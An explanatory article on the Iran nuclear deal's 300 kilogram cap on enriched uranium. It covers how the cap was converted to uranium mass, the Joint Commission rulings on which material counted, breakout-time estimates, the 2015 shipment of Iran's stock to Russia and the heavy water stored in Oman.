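# The 300 Kilogram Limit on Iran's Enriched Uranium and the Material That Did Not Count

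## What the 300 kilogram limit said and who applied it

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Under the agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program for set periods, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions in return. Six days later, the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. The main limits took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day.

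One of them capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years. Iran's uranium was in gas cylinders, oxide powder, fuel rods, drums of waste, laboratory samples and pipes, and the parties repeatedly had to decide which of this material counted toward the limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs around the world, reported on the stock in February 2017. Its figure, given in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2017), was based on the deal and on three later decisions about how to interpret it, dated 6 January 2016, 18 December 2016 and 10 January 2017.

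### Enrichment and the forms uranium takes

Mined uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. Nearly all of it is uranium-238. About 0.7%, or one atom in 140, is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Power reactors need up to about 5%, according to Scientific American, and 20% is the absolute minimum for a weapon. Weapons grade usually means 90%, the figure in Reuters' *The atomic restrictions imposed by the Iran nuclear deal* (2019). Uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low-enriched uranium. The deal limited Iran to 3.67%, roughly one atom in 27.

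Ordinary chemical processes can't separate the isotopes, which are chemically alike, so enrichment plants rely on their difference in weight. They first combine the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas when gently heated. A centrifuge then spins the gas at high speed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, and the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, collect nearer the center. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, each passing slightly richer gas to the next. The cascade produces enriched uranium and depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

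Uranium is enriched as UF6, but most power reactors run on uranium dioxide (UO2), a solid that fuel plants press into pellets and seal in metal tubes. A conversion plant removes the fluorine from the UF6 and makes an oxide powder. Some of the uranium ends up as scrap, in liquid waste, or as a coating inside the equipment. None of these steps changes the enrichment, so uranium at 3.5% in a gas cylinder is still at 3.5% in a pellet or on the inside of a pipe. But centrifuges cannot enrich the uranium in a pellet further until a chemical plant has turned it back into UF6.

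### Paragraphs 56 and 57

The cap is in the deal's annex on nuclear measures, *Annex I*, published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic arm. Paragraph 56 limited Iran's total enriched uranium stockpile to 300 kg of UF6 enriched up to 3.67%, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", for 15 years. Under paragraph 1, that period began on Implementation Day, so the cap would have run until January 2031. Iran could not have made a bomb from that amount without producing or finding more.

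The cap limited the total mass of enriched uranium rather than the mass of uranium-235, so a kilogram enriched to 2% used as much of the allowance as a kilogram enriched to 3.67%. None of the allowance could be uranium enriched above 3.67%. Paragraph 58 set separate rules for uranium oxide enriched to between 5% and 20%, which Iran had made for a research reactor in Tehran.

Iran held tonnes of enriched uranium when it signed the deal, which let it keep 5,060 centrifuges producing more at its Natanz plant. It therefore had to get rid of the surplus, both in 2015 and for as long as the centrifuges ran, and paragraph 57 allowed two ways to do so.

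Iran could downblend the excess, which means mixing it with uranium of lower enrichment. The target was the natural level, about 0.7% uranium-235. Adding natural uranium alone cannot bring the mixture all the way down to that level, so the operator has to add depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235, each kilogram at 3.67% takes about seven kilograms of it. Downblending undoes the centrifuges' work, but most dilution methods leave the material fit for enriching again, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a policy brief on Iran's present stock (FDD (2026)).

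The alternative was to sell the excess abroad at international prices and take natural uranium in return. Iran was to sign a commercial contract with a foreign buyer, with help from the other parties, and could also try to sell to a fuel bank that the IAEA was setting up in Kazakhstan. Earlier UN sanctions blocked such a trade, so the UN Security Council wrote an exception for it into the resolution. Both routes left Iran with natural uranium in place of enriched. Both also assumed that someone could collect the surplus and put it in a container, which is much harder for residue in a drain than for gas in a cylinder.

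### From 300 kilograms of gas to 202.8 kilograms of uranium

The words about "different chemical forms" call for a conversion, since a kilogram of UF6 and a kilogram of oxide do not hold the same amount of uranium. Atomic weights supply it. In CIAAW's *Standard Atomic Weights*, the reference table of the international commission that evaluates them, uranium stands at 238.029 and fluorine at 18.998. A molecule of UF6 has one uranium atom and six of fluorine:

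- weight of the fluorine: 6 × 18.998 = 113.990
- weight of the molecule: 238.029 + 113.990 = 352.019
- uranium's share: 238.029 ÷ 352.019 = 0.6762
- uranium in 300 kg of UF6: 300 × 0.6762 = 202.85 kg

The IAEA gives the result as 202.8 kg. The table's atomic weight for uranium is for the natural mixture of isotopes, and enriched uranium is slightly lighter. Correcting for an enrichment of 3.67% gives 202.83 kg, about 20 grams less.

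The same arithmetic works for the two common oxides, UO2 and U3O8.

| Form | Uranium's share of the weight | Weight holding 202.8 kg of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 67.6% | 300 kg |
| U3O8 | 84.8% | 239 kg |
| UO2 | 88.1% | 230 kg |

Expressing every form of the material as uranium mass closes two gaps. If the cap had been 300 kg of whatever compound Iran chose to keep, Iran could have turned all its gas into UO2 and held 264 kg of uranium, 30% more than 300 kg of the gas contains. Counting gas alone would have been worse, because any amount of oxide would have been legal. Using uranium mass also lets inspectors add up material in different chemical forms.

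The IAEA reported in 2017 that Iran's stock on 18 February of that year was 101.7 kg of uranium, almost exactly half the allowance. Of this, 53.6 kg was in UF6, 35.9 kg in UO2, 9.7 kg in fuel assemblies and rods, and 1.3 kg in liquid and solid scrap. The other 1.2 kg was hold-up, the material that stays behind in process lines. A year later the total was only slightly higher, at 109.5 kg, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018), but the amount in UF6 had risen to 96.4 kg, or 88% of the stock, up from 53% the year before.

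"Equivalent" in paragraph 56 means equal in uranium content, regardless of how quickly the material could be enriched further. The common unit therefore treats a kilogram of uranium in a finished fuel rod as equal to a kilogram in a cylinder of gas, although only the gas is ready for a centrifuge. Iran had nearly twice as much uranium in gas form in 2018 as in 2017, but the total counted against the cap had barely changed.

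### The IAEA measured, the Joint Commission interpreted

Two bodies shared the job of applying the cap under the deal. The Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted. The agency's Board of Governors authorized the work in August 2015, provided funds were available. The agency estimated that this work and applying the Additional Protocol, a wider inspection agreement, would together cost €9.2 million a year. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily. They had seals that sent an electronic alert if broken, and instruments that measured the enrichment of the gas as it flowed. The Director General reported to the Board and the Security Council every quarter.

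The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's participants, decided what belonged in the total, not the agency. According to the EEAS's *Annex IV*, the commission had eight members: Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, and the EU's foreign policy chief, who also coordinated its work. It met every quarter, and within a week of a member's request. Its proceedings were confidential unless it decided otherwise.

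Each member had one vote, but the Commission took most decisions by consensus. The main exception concerned inspectors' access to sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access, five of the eight votes could decide what Iran had to do. The three European states, the United States and the EU held five votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Decisions about the stockpile required consensus, so Iran, the United States and France could each block a reading of the cap they disliked. A ruling that left some material out of the count therefore needed the agreement of the governments that had pressed for the cap.

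The Commission's authority to make such rulings came from a broad clause. Most of its listed functions are specific, such as approving the design of a rebuilt reactor or deciding whether fuel made in Iran could easily be turned back into UF6. The decisions on uranium stocks rest on the last item on the list, which is to "consult and provide guidance on other implementation matters that may arise". The standard wording, which appears in the English text of the Joint Commission (2017) decision on a plant at Isfahan, is that the ruling represents "a common understanding of the scope" of the relevant commitments. On this account the Commission was establishing what the cap had always covered, not granting Iran an exception. Critics of the decisions, and much of the press, called them exemptions.

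In December 2016, Helga Schmid, the secretary general of the EEAS, sent eight of the Commission's documents to the IAEA, which circulated her letter in French as *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017). Schmid described the documents purely as clarifications and left it to the agency to report on what Iran did. She added that they did not affect Iran's obligations under its safeguards agreement, the standing arrangement by which the IAEA keeps account of nuclear material in the country. Inspectors therefore still accounted for uranium that the Commission had excluded from the 300 kg limit.

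The rulings also affected how much the public learned. Press TV (2017), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in March 2017 that the Commission's clarifications had made it possible to report more about the stock. But the IAEA was now measuring the stock by the Commission's definitions, so readers needed the Commission's decisions as well as the number to check a statement that Iran was under 300 kg. The measuring later broke down. Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022 (IAEA, 2025), and in February 2026 inspectors were still asking to check uranium stored in tunnels at Isfahan (IAEA, 2026).

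### What the text left open

Paragraph 56 applies to Iran's "total enriched uranium stockpile", but Annex I does not define a stockpile. It sets no minimum quantity below which inspectors could ignore uranium, and it has no rule for uranium too thinly spread to collect. It excludes some reactor fuel from the count, on conditions, but does not address low-enriched waste, residues or samples.

Any plant that handles enriched uranium produces contaminated filters, rags, sludge and liquids, and traces collect on laboratory benches and instruments. Inspectors also take samples and need reference materials of known enrichment to calibrate their equipment, so a strictly literal reading would count uranium against Iran's limit that is there only because of the inspections. An inspector can weigh a cylinder of UF6 and analyze a sample from it, but can only estimate the uranium in a tank of sludge,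 so a dispute over whether that uranium counts soon becomes a dispute over how much there is.

In *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016), David Albright and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that took no position for or against the deal, argued for a strict reading. They wrote that the deal is "silent" on exempting low-enriched uranium that Iran had already produced, and they took this to mean that all of it counted. The wording mostly supports them. "Total" is a strong word, and when negotiators list some exclusions, the natural inference is that they meant no others. Paragraph 58 also supports this reading, because it required Iran to export or dilute even the scrap from its more highly enriched oxide, which shows that the drafters had evidently thought about leftovers, at least the more dangerous ones.

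The argument for leaving some material out rests on the cap's purpose, which was to restrict what Iran could put back into centrifuges. The drafters' test for Iranian-made fuel was whether it could be readily reconverted to UF6, and that test suggests that a drum of contaminated rags should not count. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a technical judgment about how hard it would be to recover the uranium, and a government in a hurry to build a bomb might attempt a much more difficult recovery than a commercial operator would.

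Before the limits took effect on Implementation Day, the Institute for Science and International Security warned that Iran had a "relatively large" amount of near-20% uranium in scrap, waste and process equipment, and urged close scrutiny of its removal. The Commission took up waste, residues and samples on 6 January 2016, ten days before Implementation Day. Iran had already presented a plan for "certain enriched uranium materials", as the English text in IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016) calls them.

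## Why 300 kilograms: from stockpile to bomb material

Uranium enriched to 3.67% can't be used to build a bomb, but a state with a stock of it can reach bomb material much sooner than one starting from natural uranium. The negotiators expressed this head start as breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By the IAEA's standard, one bomb takes 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, according to the chapter *Uranium* in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), a Harvard guide to the agreement. Breakout time doesn't include turning the enriched gas into metal and building a weapon around it, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates would have taken Iran several months or longer.

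### Most of the work comes early

Enrichment removes uranium-238, and most of the removal needed to reach 90% happens before the uranium reaches 3.67%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% about 26 are left, so the plant has already removed about four-fifths of the unwanted atoms. At 20% only four are left, and at 90% there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235.

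Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of material and how far the plant enriches it. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated that enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU starting from natural uranium, but only 955 starting from uranium at 3.5%. On those figures, about three-quarters of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 3.5%. By 20%, about 90% of the work is done, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

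### How much low-enriched uranium one bomb takes

The feed that enters an enrichment plant leaves as enriched product and depleted tails. No uranium disappears on the way, and neither does any uranium-235, so two equations hold:

F = P + T

F·xf = P·xp + T·xt

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. Replacing T with F − P in the second equation and collecting terms gives the feed:

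F = P(xp − xt)/(xf − xt)

For one bomb's worth, P is 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.8 kg, xp is 0.90 and xf is 0.0367. The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. If it is 0.3%, then

F = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.0367 − 0.003) = 27.8 × 26.6 ≈ 740 kg

If the operator stops when the tails are down to the natural level of 0.711%, it needs about 840 kg. The comparable figure for the cap is 202.8 kg of uranium.

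| Uranium-235 left in the tails | Uranium at 3.67% for one bomb's worth | Share covered by a full cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 740 kg | 27% |
| 0.711% | 840 kg | 24% |
| 1.0% | 930 kg | 22% |
| 1.5% | 1,130 kg | 18% |

A stockpile at the limit could thus yield about a quarter of the material needed for one bomb. Even a plant that recovered all the uranium-235 would have reached only 30%, because 202.8 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% contains 7.4 kg of uranium-235, and one bomb takes 25 kg.

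The lower rows of the table matter because richer tails use more feed but take less enrichment work, and so less time. A state with ten tonnes in store has enough feed to waste some, while a state with 200 kg has to extract what it can from every kilogram. A large stock therefore shortens breakout both because much of the work is already done and because the operator can finish the rest faster. Estimates of a fast breakout tend to assume rich tails for this reason. The Wisconsin Project used 1%, and *Coming Up Short*, a post by the blogger strategicsimplicity that rebuilds the one-year estimate with deliberately crude arithmetic, used 1.5%.

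### From ten tonnes to 300 kilograms

Breakout time depends on the size of the stock, its enrichment, and the number and quality of the centrifuges. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that negotiators can hold breakout time steady by tightening one limit and loosening another. The US team had instructions to secure a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Eizenstat writes in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal* that a year would give Washington time to organize an international response, possibly a military one.

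At first the United States sought that year of breakout time mainly by cutting centrifuges. According to *Draft nuclear deal limits Iran's uranium centrifuges to 6,000* (Jahn and Klapper, 2015), it wanted Iran to keep 500 to 1,500, while Iran was running about 10,000 and refused to go lower. Iran preferred to give up its stock of enriched uranium. In IPS's *Zarif Reveals Iran’s Proposal for Ensuring Against “Breakout”* (2014), its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, described a plan to convert each new batch of low-enriched uranium to oxide immediately. The oxide would then become fuel for the Bushehr power reactor, and Russia would make the fuel in the early years, according to *US Demand for Deep Centrifuge Cut Is a Diplomatic Ploy* (Porter, 2014).

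Some outside experts disliked the trade. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2014) listed it first in *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran*. They judged each proposal partly on how easily Iran could reverse it, and Iran could rebuild its stockpile as long as its centrifuges were running. But Porter pointed out that their own figures supported the arithmetic behind the trade. By those figures, breakout with 10,000 centrifuges would take six months if Iran kept 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium and close to a year if it kept none.

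The talks still moved toward the trade. By September 2014, US negotiators were considering allowing Iran up to 4,500 centrifuges if its stock of gas shrank enough that breakout would take more than a year, diplomats told the Associated Press in a story that Fox News ran as *US considers softening demands on Iran nuke deal, report says*. The centrifuge number rose to 6,500 and then settled near 6,000, but the one-year minimum did not change. According to Eizenstat, Secretary of State John Kerry had convinced Zarif by the end of 2014 that the United States would accept nothing shorter. US scientists used a formula to calculate breakout time, but some of its inputs came from intelligence they could not share, which caused friction with the Iranians. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, worked through the technical questions.

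The parties announced the outline of a deal at Lausanne on 2 April 2015. In the version the White House published, Iran would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. Washington put the existing breakout time at two to three months and said the deal's limits together would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* works out from IAEA data that the 10,000 kg consisted of gas and oxide and excluded the fuel at Bushehr. The *Uranium* chapter breaks the stock down into about 7.6 tons as UF6 and 2.4 tons as oxide or being converted to oxide. Iran shipped most of the excess to Russia in December 2015.

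The reason for choosing 300 kg rather than 200 or 500 is less clear. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, the limit "was calculated to put Iran's breakout time at one year", but neither the Lausanne outline nor the deal shows the calculation. The number probably came from the American side, since the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Comparison Chart* (2015) lists 300 kg as the Obama administration's position, separately from the Lausanne terms. Physics did not require this exact figure, because a larger stockpile with fewer centrifuges would also have given a one-year breakout time.

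### Breakout estimates with and without the cap

The Wisconsin Project calculated breakout times for the 5,060 centrifuges that the deal let Iran run. Breakout would take a year starting from natural uranium, but only 2.9 months if the centrifuges had all the low-enriched uranium they could use. Cutting the number of centrifuges without cutting the stockpile would therefore have left Iran's breakout time roughly what Washington thought it already was.

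| Estimate | Centrifuges | No enriched stock | Reduced stock | Ample stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Project | 5,060 | 12 months | | 2.9 months |
| Wisconsin Project | 9,000 | 6.8 months | | 1.6 months |
| Albright and colleagues, as Porter reported | 10,000 | close to 12 months | 6 months (1,000 kg) | |

Under the deal, Iran had some enriched uranium but not enough for a bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, examined such a case in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He estimated that 6,500 centrifuges would need nine months to produce enough material for a bomb from natural uranium. Keeping 500 kg of low-enriched UF6 in Iran would shorten that by one or two months, to seven to eight months.

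The model in *Coming Up Short* gives a similar answer. It starts with 300 kg at 3.67% and 5,000 SWU a year of capacity, and assumes that Iran installs 340 more centrifuges each month. Iran then needs seven months to accumulate the 1,000 kg that the model requires for a bomb, and just under two more to enrich it to 90%. Rearranging the centrifuges brings the total closer to a year. With no stockpile at the start, accumulation would take nine months instead of seven. The model treats the 300 kg as all uranium, so it slightly exaggerates the difference the stockpile makes.

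The official estimate of 12 months had many critics, and most of the argument was about centrifuges. US officials assumed that one of Iran's first-generation machines produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used a figure of 0.66, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. Salehi had said in 2014 that they yielded "less than 2 SWUs". Heinonen and his co-author Simon Henderson took him to be measuring by the weight of UF6. Measured by the weight of uranium, 2 SWU is about 1.3, and they concluded that breakout might take seven or eight months. Since Salehi gave an upper limit, this is close to a worst case. The US figure also had some testing behind it. The Arms Control Association recounts a 2015 New York Times report that the United States had a cascade of the same machines to check its assumptions.

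Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, put breakout at about three months in an op-ed that Townhall quoted. He expected Iran to reinstall some 14,000 centrifuges from storage. Brookings replied that Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 in a year, and that inspectors could hardly miss an attempt to install twice as many. Kuperman also thought Iran could keep large amounts of enriched uranium in solid form, which he wrongly believed was outside the limit, and turn it back into gas within weeks. The Lausanne figure of 10,000 kg had to include oxide, because Iran had never had that much enriched gas, and paragraph 56 later covered other chemical forms explicitly.

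The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also uncertain. The Wisconsin Project assumed that Iran would have to produce 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, rather than 28 kg, to make a 16 kg core after losses. By that standard, a stockpile at the limit would provide about a third of the material for a bomb instead of a quarter. Brookings doubted that a state willing to risk war over its first bomb would try to make it with so little material.

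These disagreements change the estimate by months, but a larger stock still shortens the time to a weapon. Each of the critics' assumptions makes a larger stock more dangerous, because the same uranium would yield a weapon sooner if the plant were faster or the bomb needed less material.

### What uncounted uranium would add

By the mass balance, one bomb takes about 740 to 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%. If the Joint Commission left 100 kg of such uranium out of the count, Iran would have an extra 12% to 14% of a bomb's worth. Together with a stockpile at the cap, that would make a little over a third of a bomb's worth. For Iran to have enough for a whole bomb, the uncounted material would have to come to between 540 and 640 kg, roughly three times the cap.

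The extra uranium would also save Iran time. In the strategicsimplicity model, the plant makes about 90 kg of low-enriched uranium in the first month and 125 kg in the seventh. Another 100 kg at the start would save three to four weeks. Ten kilograms would save two or three days, far less than the uncertainty in any published estimate.

All this assumes that Iran could recover every gram and feed it to the centrifuges as UF6. Uranium in sludge or on the inside of a pipe would contribute at most an eighth per 100 kg. If Iran could extract only half of it, it would contribute a sixteenth, and recovering it and converting it to UF6 would take up some of the time that the extra material was supposed to save.

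But small exemptions can add up, and the 12-month estimate assumed that Iran would stay within 300 kg. The *Uranium* chapter, first published a month after the deal, counted low-enriched scrap and waste toward the limit and excluded only uranium that Iran had made into reactor fuel.

### Why the cap needed an enrichment limit

These sums are for uranium enriched to 3.67%. By the same formula, with the tails at the natural level, one bomb requires about 130 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or 42 kg at 60%. A stock of 202.8 kg, a quarter of what a bomb requires at 3.67%, would be enough for one and a half bombs at 20% and nearly five at 60%. That is why the roughly 440 kg of highly enriched uranium at issue in 2026 could be enough for around ten weapons, the figure given in Gulf News' *Iran says it has a right to enrich uranium*.

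An enrichment limit alone would also have failed, because it would have let Iran keep a large stockpile of low-enriched uranium. In November 2015 Iran had 8,306 kg of UF6 enriched to about 3.5%, which the Wisconsin Project estimated could supply seven bombs after further enrichment.

The two limits alone could not guarantee a breakout time of one year, because better centrifuges make up for a small stockpile. The deal let Iran bring in more powerful centrifuges after the first decade, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, with the 300 kg cap still in force.

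An exemption for near-20% uranium therefore needs a different measure. A kilogram of it is equivalent to about six kilograms at 3.67%, so 100 kg left out of the count would be about three-quarters of the material needed for a bomb, compared with an eighth at 3.67%. In *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) told the US Senate three weeks before the deal that Iran would have about 230 kg of near-20% uranium at the end of June. About 45 kg would be oxide powder and 50 kg would be in fuel elements for the Tehran reactor. The other 135 kg, enough for one bomb if Iran could recover it all, would be in scrap, in waste or still in process. Albright wanted this 135 kg shipped out or diluted to natural uranium. He also objected that the administration seemed willing to let Iran keep most of the near-20% uranium once it was mixed with aluminum, a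 step in making the reactor's fuel. He argued that breakout estimates should include whatever Iran could recover from the mixture.

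## The December 2015 shipment to Russia, and heavy water stored in Oman

On 28 December 2015, nineteen days before the limits took effect, a ship left the Iranian port of Bushehr for Russia carrying nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium. Kerry (2015) said in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* that the cargo was more than 25,000 pounds of "low-enriched uranium materials", including all the 20% material that Iran had not already made into fuel plates for the Tehran reactor. In *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal*, State Department spokesman Mark Toner listed the contents as uranium enriched to 5% and 20%, scrap metal and unfinished fuel plates. The shipment therefore removed much of the near-20% scrap that Albright had wanted out of the country that summer.

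Iran could also have turned its surplus enriched uranium into reactor fuel or downblended it. Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, said that making fuel would have taken two or three years and that downblending was "irrational" after all the effort of enriching the uranium, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He said a sale or exchange was easier.

The *Mikhail Dudin*, a small Belize-flagged cargo ship, carried the uranium. The Independent Barents Observer's *Here comes Iran's low-enriched uranium* tracked it by satellite as it sailed into the North Sea on its way to St. Petersburg. In 2014 the same ship had carried highly enriched uranium from Poland to a Russian base near Murmansk. IAEA inspectors were present in Iran when the cargo was packed and sealed.

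### What Iran received in return

The deal entitled Iran to natural uranium in exchange for its enriched uranium. Russia took the enriched material and provided most of the natural uranium. Kazakhstan provided the rest at the request of Iran and Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway assists in the implementation of the agreement on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2015), Norway spent about $6 million to buy the Kazakh uranium, 60,000 kg of concentrate, and transport it to Iran, and Norwegian radiation experts checked that shipment on 27 December. Norway had no inspectors present when the enriched uranium left Iran.

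Iranian officials gave two totals for the natural uranium Iran received. Clark (2015) reported for AFP on the day of the shipment that Salehi put it at about 140 tons. Salehi's spokesman, Behruz Kamalvandi, said it was 200 tonnes of yellowcake (uranium concentrate), of which the last 60 had come from Kazakhstan. The two figures agree if Salehi was counting only Russia's share, and AP also gave 140 tons as the amount due from Russia.

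By weight, Iran did well out of the exchange. Concentrate is about 85% uranium, so 200 tonnes would contain about 170 tonnes of uranium. Producing the low-enriched uranium Iran gave up would take 65 to 85 tonnes of natural uranium, depending on how much uranium-235 the plant left in the tails. The extra presumably paid for the enrichment work, but it is hard to tell whether it was enough. The Russian newspaper Izvestiya guessed that the cargo was worth at least $50 million, while 200 tonnes of concentrate at the price Norway paid, freight included, comes to about $20 million. Kamalvandi called the exchange "a very good and valuable trade".

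None of the natural uranium counted toward the 300 kg limit. A mass balance shows that 170 tonnes is enough raw material for 28 bombs, compared with about ten for the low-enriched uranium that Iran shipped out. But Iran would have to enrich the natural uranium from the beginning, so the exchange increased the time it would need to make a bomb without reducing its supply of raw material.

### Pounds, tonnes and what was weighed

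News reports and officials have put the shipment, or the stock it came from, at 25,000 pounds, 11 tonnes, 8.5 tons, close to nine tons and 12,000 kilograms. Most of the differences arise because the figures are weights of different things.

Albright (2016) gives the best public reconstruction in *Update on Iran's Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium*. He worked from the IAEA's production records and allowed for another month of enrichment after the last of them. He estimated that Iran exported 8,518 kg of UF6, plus oxide powder containing 2,676 kg of uranium. Together these come to 11,194 kg, just under 25,000 pounds. Near-20% uranium and residues from the oxide plant could have supplied another 400 pounds, which would bring the total to Kerry's figure.

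As Albright acknowledged, this sum mixes units, because it includes the fluorine in the gas but leaves out the oxygen in the powder. If the powder was UO2, it weighed about 3,040 kg, and the two materials together weighed 11,560 kg, or 25,500 pounds. That total also fits "over 25,000 pounds" and is closer to what a scale at the port would have shown, so Kerry was probably giving the weight of the compounds. The 11 tonnes in press reports is the same figure in metric units.

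| What is weighed | Low-enriched uranium shipped | The cap in the same measure |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium alone | 8.4 tonnes | 202.8 kg |
| Each compound as shipped | 11.6 tonnes | depends on the mix |
| Everything expressed as UF6 | 12.5 tonnes | 300 kg |

Salehi's 8.5 tons could refer to the UF6 alone, which it matches, or to the uranium in the whole cargo, which it nearly matches. The 12,000 kg that US officials later gave as Iran's stock before the deal is closest to the total expressed as UF6. In either unit used for the cap, Iran shipped out about 42 times what it was allowed to keep.

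The amount of near-20% uranium is the least certain figure for the shipment. Albright put it at tens of kilograms, perhaps more than 100. A hundred kilograms would be about 1% of the cargo by weight but would supply about three-quarters of the uranium needed for a bomb. Russia gave a detailed breakdown of the shipment to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. Albright argued that there was then no reason to keep the numbers from the public.

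### Breakout time and the IAEA's verification

Kerry said the shipment alone had "more than" tripled a breakout time of two to three months, which would put it at six to nine months or longer. Removing centrifuges was supposed to extend it to the promised year. His claim is consistent with the Wisconsin Project's estimates for 9,000 centrifuges with and without a stock of low-enriched uranium.

In its report of 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran was within the limit, with no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched up to 3.67%, according to Rauf in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The agency also found that Iran had made its more highly enriched oxide into fuel plates, sent it abroad or diluted it. Sanctions were lifted the same day. The finding that Iran was within the limit depended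 both on the shipment to Russia and on a Joint Commission decision, made ten days earlier, that some of the material still in Iran, including certain wastes, would not count toward the limit.

In May 2016, Stephen Mull, the State Department's coordinator for the deal, told Congress that 98% of Iran's enriched material had left the country (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Iran Nuclear Deal Oversight*, part 2, 2016). The figure is plausible, since a stock exactly at the 300 kilogram cap would have been a little over 2% of what Iran had before.

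### Where in Russia?

Mull had a harder time at the committee's first hearing, on 11 February 2016. Chris Smith, a Republican from New Jersey, asked where the uranium was and who was guarding it. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Iran Nuclear Deal Oversight* (2016), Mull answered that it was on a Russian ship and under Russian control. He believed it would arrive very soon if it had not already, and as far as he knew, Russia had not yet decided where to put it. Smith asked whether Americans could go and check, and Mull said they could not. IAEA inspectors had verified the loading, but after that the material was Russia's responsibility. Smith called this a flaw in the deal.

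After the hearing, an unnamed senior official said the uranium was in Russia and would go to a secure location, World Israel News reported. Washington may never have learned the exact location. A source at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had already told Izvestiya that the cargo would go to several sites depending on its composition, and that the company would not name them because it feared terrorism.

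Mull defended himself by saying that the only important question was whether the uranium would go back to Iran, and that the United States would know if "one piece of dust" returned. That claim was too strong. Inspectors were watching Iran's declared plants, where unexplained uranium would show up in the accounts, but they could not be sure of noticing a cylinder delivered to a secret plant.

Even so, knowing where Russia stored the uranium would have added little protection. Russia has its own enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium, so it could have secretly supplied Iran with other material without touching the cylinders from Bushehr. Russia also owned the shipment, which it had received in exchange for natural uranium, and Iran had no right to ask for it back. Meanwhile, the Joint Commission was allowing a looser arrangement for heavy water stored in Oman.

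### The heavy-water decision of 14 January 2016

Heavy water is water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Such a reactor also produces plutonium, which, like highly enriched uranium, can be used in nuclear bombs. Iran made heavy water at Arak, where it had been building a reactor of this type. The deal estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes until a redesigned reactor started up, and required Iran to offer the excess for export and deliver it to a foreign buyer.

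As Implementation Day approached, Iran had about 180 tonnes of heavy water and no buyer for the surplus. *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) says Iran did not want to stop production or dilute the excess with ordinary water, though dilution would have been safe and easy. Instead, Iran gave the Joint Commission a plan to move the surplus abroad, which the Commission approved on 14 January, two days before Implementation Day.

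The Joint Commission's decision required Iran to transfer any heavy water above 130 tonnes out of the country before Implementation Day. The material would stay outside Iran, subject to IAEA verification, "in anticipation of the expeditious sale and delivery to international buyers". The decision did not name Oman, where the heavy water went, or set a deadline for selling it. It also did not specify who would own the heavy water until it was sold, though in practice Iran did.

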